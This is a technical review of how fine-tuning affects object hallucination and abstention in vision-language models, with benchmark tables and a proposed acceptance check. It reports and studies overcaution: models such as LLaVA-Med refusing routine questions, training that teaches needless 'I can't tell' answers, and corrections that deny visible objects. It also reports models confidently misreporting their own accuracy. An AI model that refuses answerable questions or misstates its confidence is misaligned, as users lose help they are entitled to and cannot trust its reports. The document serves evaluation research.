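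Photographs in which nobody could tell whether an object is present should be counted separately. Effective Reliability gives no credit for abstaining on them, so including them would lower the best possible score without distinguishing justified refusals from unjustified ones. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, also argues for separate measures of correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

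### Letting a model abstain when it is unsure

The comparison above is a little unfair to the base model, because it too could abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. Selective visual question answering adds an abstention rule to an existing model. The model $f$ produces an answer to the image and question $x$, a second function $g'$ estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the system gives the answer only if $g'(x)$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the estimates are informative, the error rate.

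Whitehead and colleagues compared several ways to estimate this confidence. The simplest uses the probability the model assigned to its answer. Their best method, Selector, trains a small network on the model's internal representations of the image, the question and the answer. They trained it on 86,000 validation questions from VQAv2, chose thresholds on another 22,000 and tested on 106,000. The table shows the score and answer rate of CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of their four question-answering models.

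| When the model abstains | $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.7% (answers 100%) | −153.3% (100%) | −2,162.8% (100%) |
| Low probability | 54.8% (82%) | 21.9% (38%) | 2.8% (7%) |
| Low Selector estimate | 55.5% (79%) | 25.9% (40%) | 8.0% (11%) |
| Only when the answer is wrong | 70.0% (78%) | 70.0% (78%) | 70.0% (78%) |

The last row is an ideal that no real method reaches. At a penalty of 100, the real methods avoid most mistakes by refusing about nine questions in ten, including many that the model would have answered correctly. When both models used their own probabilities to decide when to answer, CLIP-ViL, the most accurate model, could answer 6.8% of questions with a 1% error rate, while the less accurate ViLBERT could answer 7.5%.

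These models date from 2021 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but one cause of needless abstention still matters for object names. Whitehead and colleagues point out that a model can split probability between synonyms. If it gives "samovar" 0.4, "urn" 0.3 and "tea urn" 0.2, the total for the object is 0.9, but a rule that uses only the top answer puts confidence at 0.4. Fine-tuning that makes "container" more likely could cause more of these splits. The evaluator should add up the probabilities of acceptable names before applying a threshold.

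Unfamiliar questions make the threshold much less reliable. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) mixed VQAv2 questions with questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to make models trained on VQAv2 fail. The photographs overlap, so only the questions are new, and the result is not direct evidence about unfamiliar object names.

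Learning from Your Peers is a method that improves the training of Selector. A model may have memorised the answers to its training questions, which makes them all look easy. The method therefore splits the training data into ten parts and trains ten models, each on nine of the parts. Each model then answers the questions in the part it did not see. Selector learns from these results which questions are hard, and the final system uses one model trained on all the data.

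| OFA-Large | VQAv2 only | 90% VQAv2, 10% AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Answer rate at 1% error, using its own probabilities | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| Answer rate at 1% error, using the improved Selector | 32.9% | 25.4% |

When one question in ten was an unfamiliar one from AdVQA, accuracy fell by three points. The share of questions the model could answer at a 1% error rate, using its own probabilities to decide when to abstain, fell almost to zero. A few confident mistakes are enough to cause this drop, because each must be offset by 99 correct answers. Performance fell further as the share of AdVQA questions grew. When they made up two thirds of the test, even the improved Selector could answer only about 10% of questions at a 5% error rate.

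These answer rates are also based on the best threshold for each test set. In practice somebody has to set the threshold beforehand, as Dancette and colleagues did using VQAv2 questions. On the mixed test with a penalty of 100, OFA-Large then scored −2.5% with its own probabilities, which is worse than answering nothing, and 10.3% with the improved Selector. The warehouse developer would face the same difficulty after tuning a threshold on forklifts and pallets. The evaluator should keep that threshold when testing guitars and report the resulting out-of-domain answer rate and error.

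### How fine-tuning can teach guessing or abstaining

A threshold sits outside the model, but fine-tuning can also change what the model itself does when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism for this. When a training example involves something the base model knows, the model can learn to connect the question to its answer. When it doesn't, that connection is hard to learn. The model can still reduce its loss by learning which answers are common among the unfamiliar examples and giving those regardless of the input. They call this a "blind guess":

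$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution of answers for all unfamiliar examples. For ordinary fine-tuning, the best $P$ matches how often each answer occurs in those examples.

Suppose the base model can't make out the main object in 1,000 warehouse photographs, and staff have labelled it "pallet" in 500, "hand truck" in 300 and "conveyor belt" in 200. Without using the image, the best the model can do is give these names probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under this mechanism, when the model later receives a picture of a machine it has never encountered, it should tend to make the same guesses and call the machine a pallet about half the time. If the staff had written "an object I can't identify" in those 1,000 cases, the model would tend to use that phrase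 instead.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a text-only language model. They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the base model answered it, then changed only the targets of the unfamiliar training examples. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, one training set had correct answers spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the answers to the unfamiliar examples were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

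An experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, compared three kinds of training. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with the same proportion of "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and the model also abstained regardless of familiarity. For the warehouse, this suggests that adding "I can't tell" to randomly chosen photographs would teach over-refusal. The developer should add it to photographs on which the base model fails.

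Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Both reward schemes gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In the first, abstaining also lost 3 points, so guessing could never do worse. In the second, abstaining scored zero, which is better than the average of $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points for a random guess among four options. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more under the first scheme and abstained more under the second. The second scheme is equivalent to Effective Reliability with a penalty of 1.5 for a wrong answer.

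The mechanism doesn't apply directly to every out-of-domain object. Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same distribution as the training questions and varied only whether the model had learned the answer. A guitar differs from their unknown cases because the base model recognises it and only the fine-tuning text leaves it out. The prediction applies best to objects that are new in all of the model's training. If a VLM started calling guitars pallets after fine-tuning, it could be guessing blindly, but name suppression could produce much the same caption.

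Gekhman and colleagues measured the benefit and drawback of relabelling. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, again text-only, on factual questions, half known to the model and half unknown. One version used the true answers, and the other replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". They tested each version at two points, first when performance on separate development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs, when the model had learned all its training examples. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

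| Targets for unknown facts | Training | Answered | Accuracy on answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| True answer | 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

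Relabelling raised accuracy on answered questions by almost 19 points and stopped it from falling with longer training. But the relabelled model gave fewer correct answers in total. On at least 6.7% of the test questions, the ordinary model was right and the relabelled one wasn't, which suggests some over-refusal. Relabelling is still worthwhile unless wrong answers do very little harm. With early stopping, the relabelled model has the higher Effective Reliability whenever the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.2.

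Removing the unknown examples also prevented most of the damage from long training, though it would not teach a model to abstain. When the model had learned more unknown facts, it did worse even on types of question it had not trained on. This is the result closest to out-of-domain hallucination, but it comes from one language model, and accuracy on text-only questions is only a proxy for how often a model invents objects in an image.

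### Abstention and over-refusal in VLMs

There is less evidence from VLMs, and it is less encouraging about easy fixes. Dancette and colleagues trained Selector, the part of their system that decides whether to answer, on additional questions from two other datasets. One was VizWiz, which contains blind people's questions about their own photographs, including some that can't be answered from the image. For OFA-Base on the mixed test with 10% AdVQA, the answer rate went from 19.0% to 18.5% at 1% error and from 59.0% to 59.4% at 10% error. These changes are tiny and come from single runs, so the extra data probably made no practical difference. The additional training applied only to Selector, so a VLM fine-tuned to write "I can't tell" might respond differently.

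*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies that more direct case by comparing how instructions, types of post-training and changes to internal activations affect refusals to the same unanswerable question. The questions come from MoHoBench, which scores whether a model refuses, whether its reason makes sense and whether it remains helpful in general. Judging the reason is useful because, unlike a bare refusal, "I can't tell, the label faces away" is easy to check against the photograph.

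Medical VLMs can refuse too often on some questions and too rarely on others. *CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four medical models and two general ones on about 41,000 questions. It reports "severe over-cautiousness" in LLaVA-Med, which refused even routine medical questions more often than the other models, and attributes this to overly conservative tuning. Yet the medical models seldom refused when heavy noise was added to the images, and they kept answering questions about types of scan they knew little about, although abstaining would have been warranted in both cases. A single refusal rate would combine the two failures and might look reasonable.

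Xia and colleagues also asked each model whether it was sure its answer was accurate. If the replies were reliable, they would be a simple way to decide when a model should abstain. On average, LLaVA-Med was confidently wrong on 38% of questions and the other three medical models on 53% to 59%, compared with 17% for Qwen-VL-Chat, a general model. Rates varied widely between datasets, from as low as 6% on a set of chest X-rays to as high as 91% on heart scans.

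On two of the datasets, Med-Flamingo's share of confidently wrong answers and its share of correct self-assessments add up to exactly 100%, so it never doubted a right answer. The simplest explanation is that it said "yes" every time it was asked to assess an answer. As with questions about guitars, the evaluator should check whether a model doubts its answers more often when they are wrong before counting those doubts as caution.

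As in Cao and Peng's comparison, the medical models were not fine-tuned from these general models, so the results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

### Caution in captions

When a captioning model is uncertain about objects, it usually leaves them out or writes a shorter caption instead of indicating that it can't tell. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *HallE-Control* that InstructBLIP's low CHAIR scores depend on its short captions. When they prompted it for detailed captions of 100 photographs, 22.3% of the objects it named were invented, about the same as for the other models.

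Their method tries to control how much a model infers beyond what it can see. They first ran an object-recognition model over COCO photographs to separate the labelled objects that it could detect from those that it missed. GPT-4 then wrote captions using only the detected objects. A second set of captions kept the missed objects as well, in square brackets. The researchers froze LLaVA and trained one extra layer, $W$, which changes the language model's final internal state $e$ before it chooses a word:

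$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e$$

During training, $\varepsilon$ was −1 for captions with only detected objects and +1 for the others. Afterwards, a user can choose any value in between. At −1, captions might contain fewer invented objects, but also fewer real ones.

| Model | Setting | Invented, of objects named | True objects covered | Objects named | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | Original | 25.3% | 33.6% | 9.3 | 110 |
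| LLaVA 7B | $\varepsilon = +1$ | 26.6% | 32.8% | 9.7 | 109 |
| LLaVA 7B | $\varepsilon = -1$ | 20.9% | 33.9% | 8.0 | 134 |
| LLaVA 13B | Original | 16.0% | 33.4% | 8.9 | 109 |
| LLaVA 13B | $\varepsilon = +1$ | 14.6% | 36.1% | 8.4 | 102 |
| LLaVA 13B | $\varepsilon = -1$ | 6.4% | 34.4% | 8.8 | 136 |

The expected trade-off barely appears. Moving from +1 to −1 lowered the share of invented objects in both models, while coverage rose by one point in the smaller model and fell by two in the larger one. With only 100 photographs, coverage changes that small could be due to chance. The captions also became longer, so brevity can't explain the drop in invented objects.

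The 13B result probably looks better than it should. That version kept the brackets around inferred objects, and Zhai, Yang and colleagues say they changed the CHAIR definitions slightly to score bracketed captions. The 7B version had no brackets, so its smaller improvement is easier to interpret. But it named 1.7 fewer objects per caption at −1 than at +1. Multiplying the averages suggests that only about half of those were invented, so it may also have lost some true mentions that the coverage score doesn't count, such as repeated ones.

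The brackets may be more useful than the control setting, because they let a model mark an object as uncertain without leaving it out. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA 7B on the bracketed captions. Of the objects it then put in brackets, 64% were invented, compared with 17% of those outside. A reader could treat the bracketed objects as guesses, but deleting them all would also remove the 36% that were real.

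The extra layer learned what to leave out by training on objects that a detector missed in COCO photographs. It was tested on photographs from Visual Genome, whose images overlap with COCO. In warehouse photographs, the −1 setting might leave out more guitars than forklifts, and only separate coverage figures for in-domain and out-of-domain objects would show this.

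## Training against hallucination and checking the result on out-of-domain objects

If a fine-tuned model invents too many objects, a developer can train it again to correct this. Preference training teaches the model to favour captions without invented objects. Output-layer correction changes only the layer that converts the model's internal state into word probabilities, and contrastive training changes the image encoder. These methods directly target invented objects, whereas K-Replay and early stopping preserve the model's object vocabulary, "I don't know" training teaches it to abstain, and ClipTTT adapts it at test time.

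Corrective training is also fine-tuning, with its own set of objects. It may reduce hallucination only for those objects, or it may reduce it for all objects by making the model name fewer of them. Most of the results below come from LLaVA-1.5, so a current model may gain less.

### Ranking captions by CHAIR

Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, turn CHAIR into a training signal. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, has five steps:

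1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt about an image.
2. An object detector lists the COCO objects in the image.
3. A script computes CHAIR$_i$ for both answers, using the detector's list as the truth. The answer with the lower score becomes the winner.
4. The script discards pairs with equal scores, which removes nearly 90% of the data.
5. The model trains on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

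The method needs no human labels and no larger model to judge the answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it produced 70,000 pairs. DPO, applied here through LoRA, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The winning answer is $y_w$ and the losing answer is $y_l$. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.5$ but only to 0.56 with $\beta = 0.2$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore pushes the model further from where it started.

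The table shows the effect on AMBER scores. AMBER is a benchmark that measures how often image descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image, and how many of the objects in the image they mention. REVERSE, a competing method, trains a model to detect and rewrite doubtful phrases.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Invented, of objects named | Answers with an invention | True objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
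| Original | 7.6% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.8% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| REVERSE | 4.0% | 10.2% | 26.9% |

REVERSE produces the fewest answers containing invented objects, but it covers barely half as many objects as the original model. CHAIR-DPO offers a much better trade-off, losing three to five points of coverage. Its answers may also be shorter. In one published example, the description of a woman painting a wall shrinks from about 85 words to about 50. The shorter version omits two invented people and a chair but adds the woman's glasses.

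General ability changed differently in the two models. At $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 1,474 to 1,519 points on MME, a broad perception test, but lost 1.7 points on questions about diagrams. LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar model with a newer language model, fell from 1,532 to 1,413 on MME and lost two to three points on three tests of academic questions and diagrams.

The main results don't report objects outside the detector's list separately, so they don't show whether the method reduces hallucination of out-of-domain objects. The detector and the synonym list both use COCO's 80 classes, so two captions that differ only in an invented guitar receive equal scores, and the pair is discarded. In the warehouse the method could do harm, because a script without an exception for hand trucks would again count them as trucks. The detector would probably find no truck, and the correct caption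 would lose the comparison. One of the tests also uses the same COCO vocabulary as the training signal, so an evaluator should confirm the improvement with yes-or-no questions or human checks.

### Correcting the first false sentence

DPO on whole answers doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, build preference pairs from single sentences instead. They had found that removing an invented object from the second sentence of a description made invented objects rarer in later sentences.

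In the SENTINEL method, the model samples several candidates for the next sentence. A parser extracts the objects, and two detectors that can search for any named object look for each one in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if it names an object that neither detector finds, and as faithful if both detectors find every object it names. The method ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It pairs a hallucinated sentence with a faithful one, adds the faithful one to the description and moves on to the next sentence. Training then applies the DPO loss only to the paired sentences, given the description that precedes them.

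SENTINEL needed only 8,600 preference pairs from about 4,000 images to train LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table compares it with RLAIF-V, another preference method, which builds its pairs from a model's feedback and trains in repeated rounds. Object HalBench scores descriptions of COCO photographs.

| Score | Original | SENTINEL | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an invention, Object HalBench | 52.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
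| Answers with an invention, AMBER | 35.5% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary questions about images (VQAv2) | 78.5% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 58.2% | 58.2% | 55.1% |
| Science questions with images (ScienceQA) | 66.8% | 69.2% | 68.2% |
| Mixed open questions (MM-Vet) | 31.0 | 32.6 | 29.9 |

Intervening early seems to help. When Peng and colleagues applied standard DPO to whole captions, with the same number of pairs, 10.1% of answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object, compared with 4.3% for early intervention. Keeping the model's own wording made a smaller difference. When GPT-4 rewrote the training sentences, the rate rose to 4.8% and the MM-Vet score fell by 1.3 points.

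The main results leave out coverage and caption length, so they don't show how much of the 92% reduction on Object HalBench came from naming fewer objects. Stable scores on ordinary questions are only partly reassuring, because a model can answer questions well and still write sparse captions.

SENTINEL has no fixed object list, so it should suit the warehouse better than CHAIR-DPO. A guitar can enter the training pairs if both detectors recognise guitars, but the method will skip samovars if the detectors disagree about them. The main results don't separate objects that the training pairs mention from objects they don't. Peng and colleagues use "in-domain" to mean that the sentences in their data come from the model itself.

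### Changing only the output layer

Preference training can spread small changes through much of the language model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, AAAI 2026) change only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the weights. They chose that layer after testing models on 500 COCO training photographs and on copies in which a black patch covered one object. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified the covered object as present in 51% of the copies.

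They then trained simple classifiers to detect objects from the model's internal state at different depths. The classifiers for the last layer before the output were right on 94.9% of the covered photographs, while the model's answers were right on 80.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that the output layer fails to use information the model already has. That is plausible, but each classifier had an easier task than the model, since it was trained on labelled examples to detect one kind of object.

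Their method, Obliviate, first has the model caption images from its own training data again. A script compares each caption with the reference and cuts out the phrase around each invented object, such as "there is a chair". Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} + \alpha \sum_{\delta} \log p_\theta(\delta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ is the ordinary loss on correct text, $\delta$ is an invented phrase in its original context and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Minimising the second term makes the invented phrases less probable. For LLaVA-1.5, the training used 12,000 captions with inventions and 36,000 other examples. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later model, it took 10 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for full fine-tuning.

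The table gives results for an older and a newer model. The "yes" rates after correction follow from the published scores.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With Obliviate | Qwen2-VL-7B | With Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to covered objects | 51.0% | 15.8% | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| "Yes" to visible objects | 95.4% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 92.2% |
| Answers with an invention, Object HalBench | 46.7% | 34.7% | 15.7% | 15.3% |
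| Open-ended answers (LLaVA-Bench) | 61.5 | 63.5 | 84.6 | 86.2 |

After the correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B reports far fewer covered objects as present, but it also misses 18% of the visible ones, up from under 5%. F1 still rises, so the headline scores don't show this loss. The loss is smaller for Qwen2-VL-7B, but its captions contain almost as many hallucinated objects as before.

Li and colleagues' main results include a score for how informative the answers are, which didn't fall for either model, but not coverage or caption length. They also don't include a separate test on objects outside the correction data. The "out-of-domain" gains that Li and colleagues report are on other kinds of task, such as counting, identifying colours and reading text. For instance, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score on MME rose from 1,273 to 1,365.

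An output-layer correction could also suppress the names of objects that are present. The layer has one weight vector per token, so making "chair" less probable in false phrases changes the vector used for every image. Correct captions that mention chairs counteract this change. If the model often hallucinates umbrellas and the correct captions never mention one, nothing in the training counteracts the change to the "umbrella" vector.

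### Retraining the image encoder

Contrastive training of the image encoder is meant to reduce hallucination before the language model receives the image. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) start from CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and many other VLMs. CLIP was trained to match images with captions from the web, but the wrong captions usually described entirely different pictures, so it seldom had to detect a single false object.

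Their dataset, OHD-Caps, gives each image one correct caption and 27 altered ones. GPT-4 inserts absent objects to make 21 of these, and removes or changes details to make the other six. The absent objects come from random, popular and adversarial sampling, as in POPE. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{\exp(I \cdot T^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{T} \exp(I \cdot T/\tau)}$$

where $I$ is the image's vector, $T^+$ is the correct caption's vector and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates captions. The sum covers the correct caption, the altered ones and captions of other images. The loss falls when the correct caption matches the image better than the rest. A matching loss compares each caption with several images, and two smaller terms keep a margin between correct, altered and unrelated captions. The training set has 8,000 images from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30K, another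 captioned photograph collection.

The test measures how often an encoder ranks the correct caption first among the 28, where guessing would give 3.6%. NegCLIP and CECLIP are earlier encoders trained on altered COCO captions. The last column shows accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training.

| Encoder | COCO | nocaps, out-of-domain | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 15.2% | 10.2% | 63.3% |
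| NegCLIP | 32.8% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| CECLIP | 52.8% | 23.4% | 40.4% |
| OHD-Caps encoder | 80.4% | 82.0% | 60.5% |

CECLIP shows why testing only on familiar objects can mislead. It beats NegCLIP by 20 points on COCO but does slightly worse than NegCLIP on nocaps, and it lost 23 points on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that it has partly memorized COCO's original captions. Both encoders beat the original CLIP on nocaps, so the training helped there, but much less than the COCO score suggests.

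The OHD-Caps encoder does equally well on both sets, but this doesn't prove that it learned to check objects. GPT-4 altered the test captions with the same prompts as the training captions, so the encoder may partly be detecting the editing. Averages can also hide losses on individual tests. The larger version lost one point on average across the classification tests but almost nine on traffic signs.

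#### What the new encoder does inside a VLM

Liu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with the larger OHD-Caps encoder and tested it on POPE questions. The rates below for absent objects are calculated from the published recall and shares of "yes" answers.

| Photographs | "Yes" to absent objects | "Yes" to present objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 21.1% → 8.7% | 91.9% → 85.1% |
| Flickr30K | 49.3% → 25.6% | 96.9% → 88.0% |
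| nocaps | 39.3% → 21.4% | 92.7% → 84.0% |

Of the three corrective approaches, only this one has a result on objects chosen to be out-of-domain, and that result is fairly good. The gap in false "yes" answers between nocaps and COCO shrank from 18.2 points to 12.7. However, the model also wrongly answered "no" more often about objects that were present, and this increase was slightly larger on nocaps. "Out-of-domain" here is relative to COCO, so some of these object names may have appeared in the Flickr30K captions or among the inserted objects.

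Captions changed much less than answers. On COCO, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 14.9% to 14.5%, while coverage and length stayed about the same. On AMBER, that share fell from 7.2% to 6.5%, and coverage fell by 1.3 points. Scores on four question-answering tests of general ability changed by about a point or less.

#### A disputed drop in accuracy

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, point out that in one of that study's results, LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy on COCO fell from 85.4% to 81.2% with the retrained encoder and full fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that the encoder's capacity may not be the main cause of hallucination.

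The drop in accuracy to 81.2% is probably a misprint. The recall and "yes" share reported with it imply an accuracy of about 88%, and F1 rose from 86.4% to 87.9%. The same column also lists 81.2% for Flickr30K, where it agrees with the other scores. The version trained with LoRA improved from 85.7% to 88.3%.

Their own experiment is a better argument. CLIP normally compares an image with a whole sentence, which can hide one false noun among many true ones. Oh and Hwang average the score for the whole sentence $s$ with a separate score for each of its $N$ nouns $n_i$:

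$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

With this formula and no retraining, the larger CLIP chose the correct caption for 62.2% of COCO images instead of 22.6%, and for 46.6% of nocaps images instead of 12.4%. The encoder evidently had information about the objects that the usual score didn't use. But the retrained encoder reached 84.0% on COCO and 85.2% on nocaps in the paper's reproduction, so better scoring doesn't replace training.

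They also found that OHD-Caps training changed CLIP's text vectors as well as its image vectors, and they suggest that it made the text encoder better at telling captions apart. This may explain why the gains were so much larger in caption ranking than in LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder.

Oh and Hwang used their score to filter the image-caption pairs that train LLaVA's connecting layer. Keeping the best-scoring 70% of pairs raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%. Since guessing gives 50% and the other filtering levels gave between 50.1% and 51.8%, this is weak evidence that the training data causes hallucination. They did not test the instruction-tuning stage that follows.

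#### Editing the image instead of the caption

A newer method applies contrastive training to the whole VLM. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) collect wrong answers that Qwen3.5-9B is likely to give, then edit each image until the wrong answer becomes right. For a picture of a cat under a chair, the wrong answer might be that the cat is on the chair, so the edited picture shows it there. Training teaches the model to match each answer to the image for which it is correct. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false assumptions, and by 11.3 points on MMVP, which uses pairs of similar images.

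For object names, this design has an advantage over making false phrases less probable. If a model invents a guitar, training penalises the word "guitar" for the original photograph but rewards it for a version edited to include one. This should keep training from suppressing the word, though the headline gains don't measure whether it does.

### Whether the improvement lasts in conversation

Li and colleagues also used CEDI, their conversational test, to compare four mitigation methods with their base models on 200 images. Only RLAIF-V consistently reduced hallucination. The others did about as well as their base models or worse.

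RLAIF-V also lost about three points on ordinary questions and on questions about text in Peng and colleagues' comparison. Its HallusionBench score fell from 46.9% to 35.4%. Hallucinating less in conversation therefore doesn't make it the best choice for every use.

Two tests of OPERA, a method that changes how a model picks words without changing its weights, gave opposite results. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, OPERA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers containing a hallucination from 52.7% to 45.3%. In the CEDI study's conversations, human annotators found errors in 48.9% of sentences from LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA, compared with 38.3% for ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B. OPERA also did worse in single captions, at 44.7% compared with 18.3%, so the conversational setting can't fully explain the result. The annotators also counted errors in attributes and relations, which may explain some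 of the difference between the two tests.

### An acceptance check for a corrected model

Before correcting the warehouse model, the developer should set aside some out-of-domain objects, perhaps 20 of the 40, and keep their names out of all correction data, including altered captions and answers sampled from the model. Otherwise the correction may work only for the objects named in that data, and the test would not reveal this.

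The evaluator then compares the model before and after correction on new photographs:

| Score | In-domain objects | Out-of-domain objects kept out of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to absent objects | Must not rise | Must fall |
| CHAIR$_i$ among the first three objects named | Must not rise | Must fall, if captions name enough of them |
| "Yes" to present objects | Must not fall | Must not fall |
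| Coverage in captions | Must not fall | Must not fall |
| Correct choice among names | Must not fall | Must not fall |
| Answer rate on clear photographs | Must not fall | Must not fall |

Training also must not reduce the model's general ability, as measured by tests that resemble its actual work. If people will talk to the model, training must reduce hallucination in multi-turn conversations too.

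"Must not fall" needs a margin, because scores always vary a little. If the developer will tolerate a loss of two points, the model passes only when the whole 95% interval for the change lies above −2. A measured loss of one point with an interval from −4 to +2 does not pass, because the true loss could be four points. If the rule required only that the loss not be statistically significant, a smaller test would make passing easier, because small tests rarely find significant differences.

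The table applies part of the check to two invented corrections of the warehouse model.

| Score | Before | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to absent in-domain objects | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| "Yes" to absent out-of-domain objects | 18% | 5% | 11% |
| "Yes" to present in-domain objects | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| "Yes" to present out-of-domain objects | 88% | 61% | 87% |

Correction A has the lower hallucination rate in both groups, and it would look better in a test on forklifts and pallets alone. But it now wrongly reports as absent 39% of the guitars, umbrellas and other out-of-domain objects in plain view, so it fails. Correction B passes if its intervals are narrow enough. Its out-of-domain hallucination rate is 11%, slightly below the base model's 12%, so it has reversed the increase from the warehouse fine-tuning.
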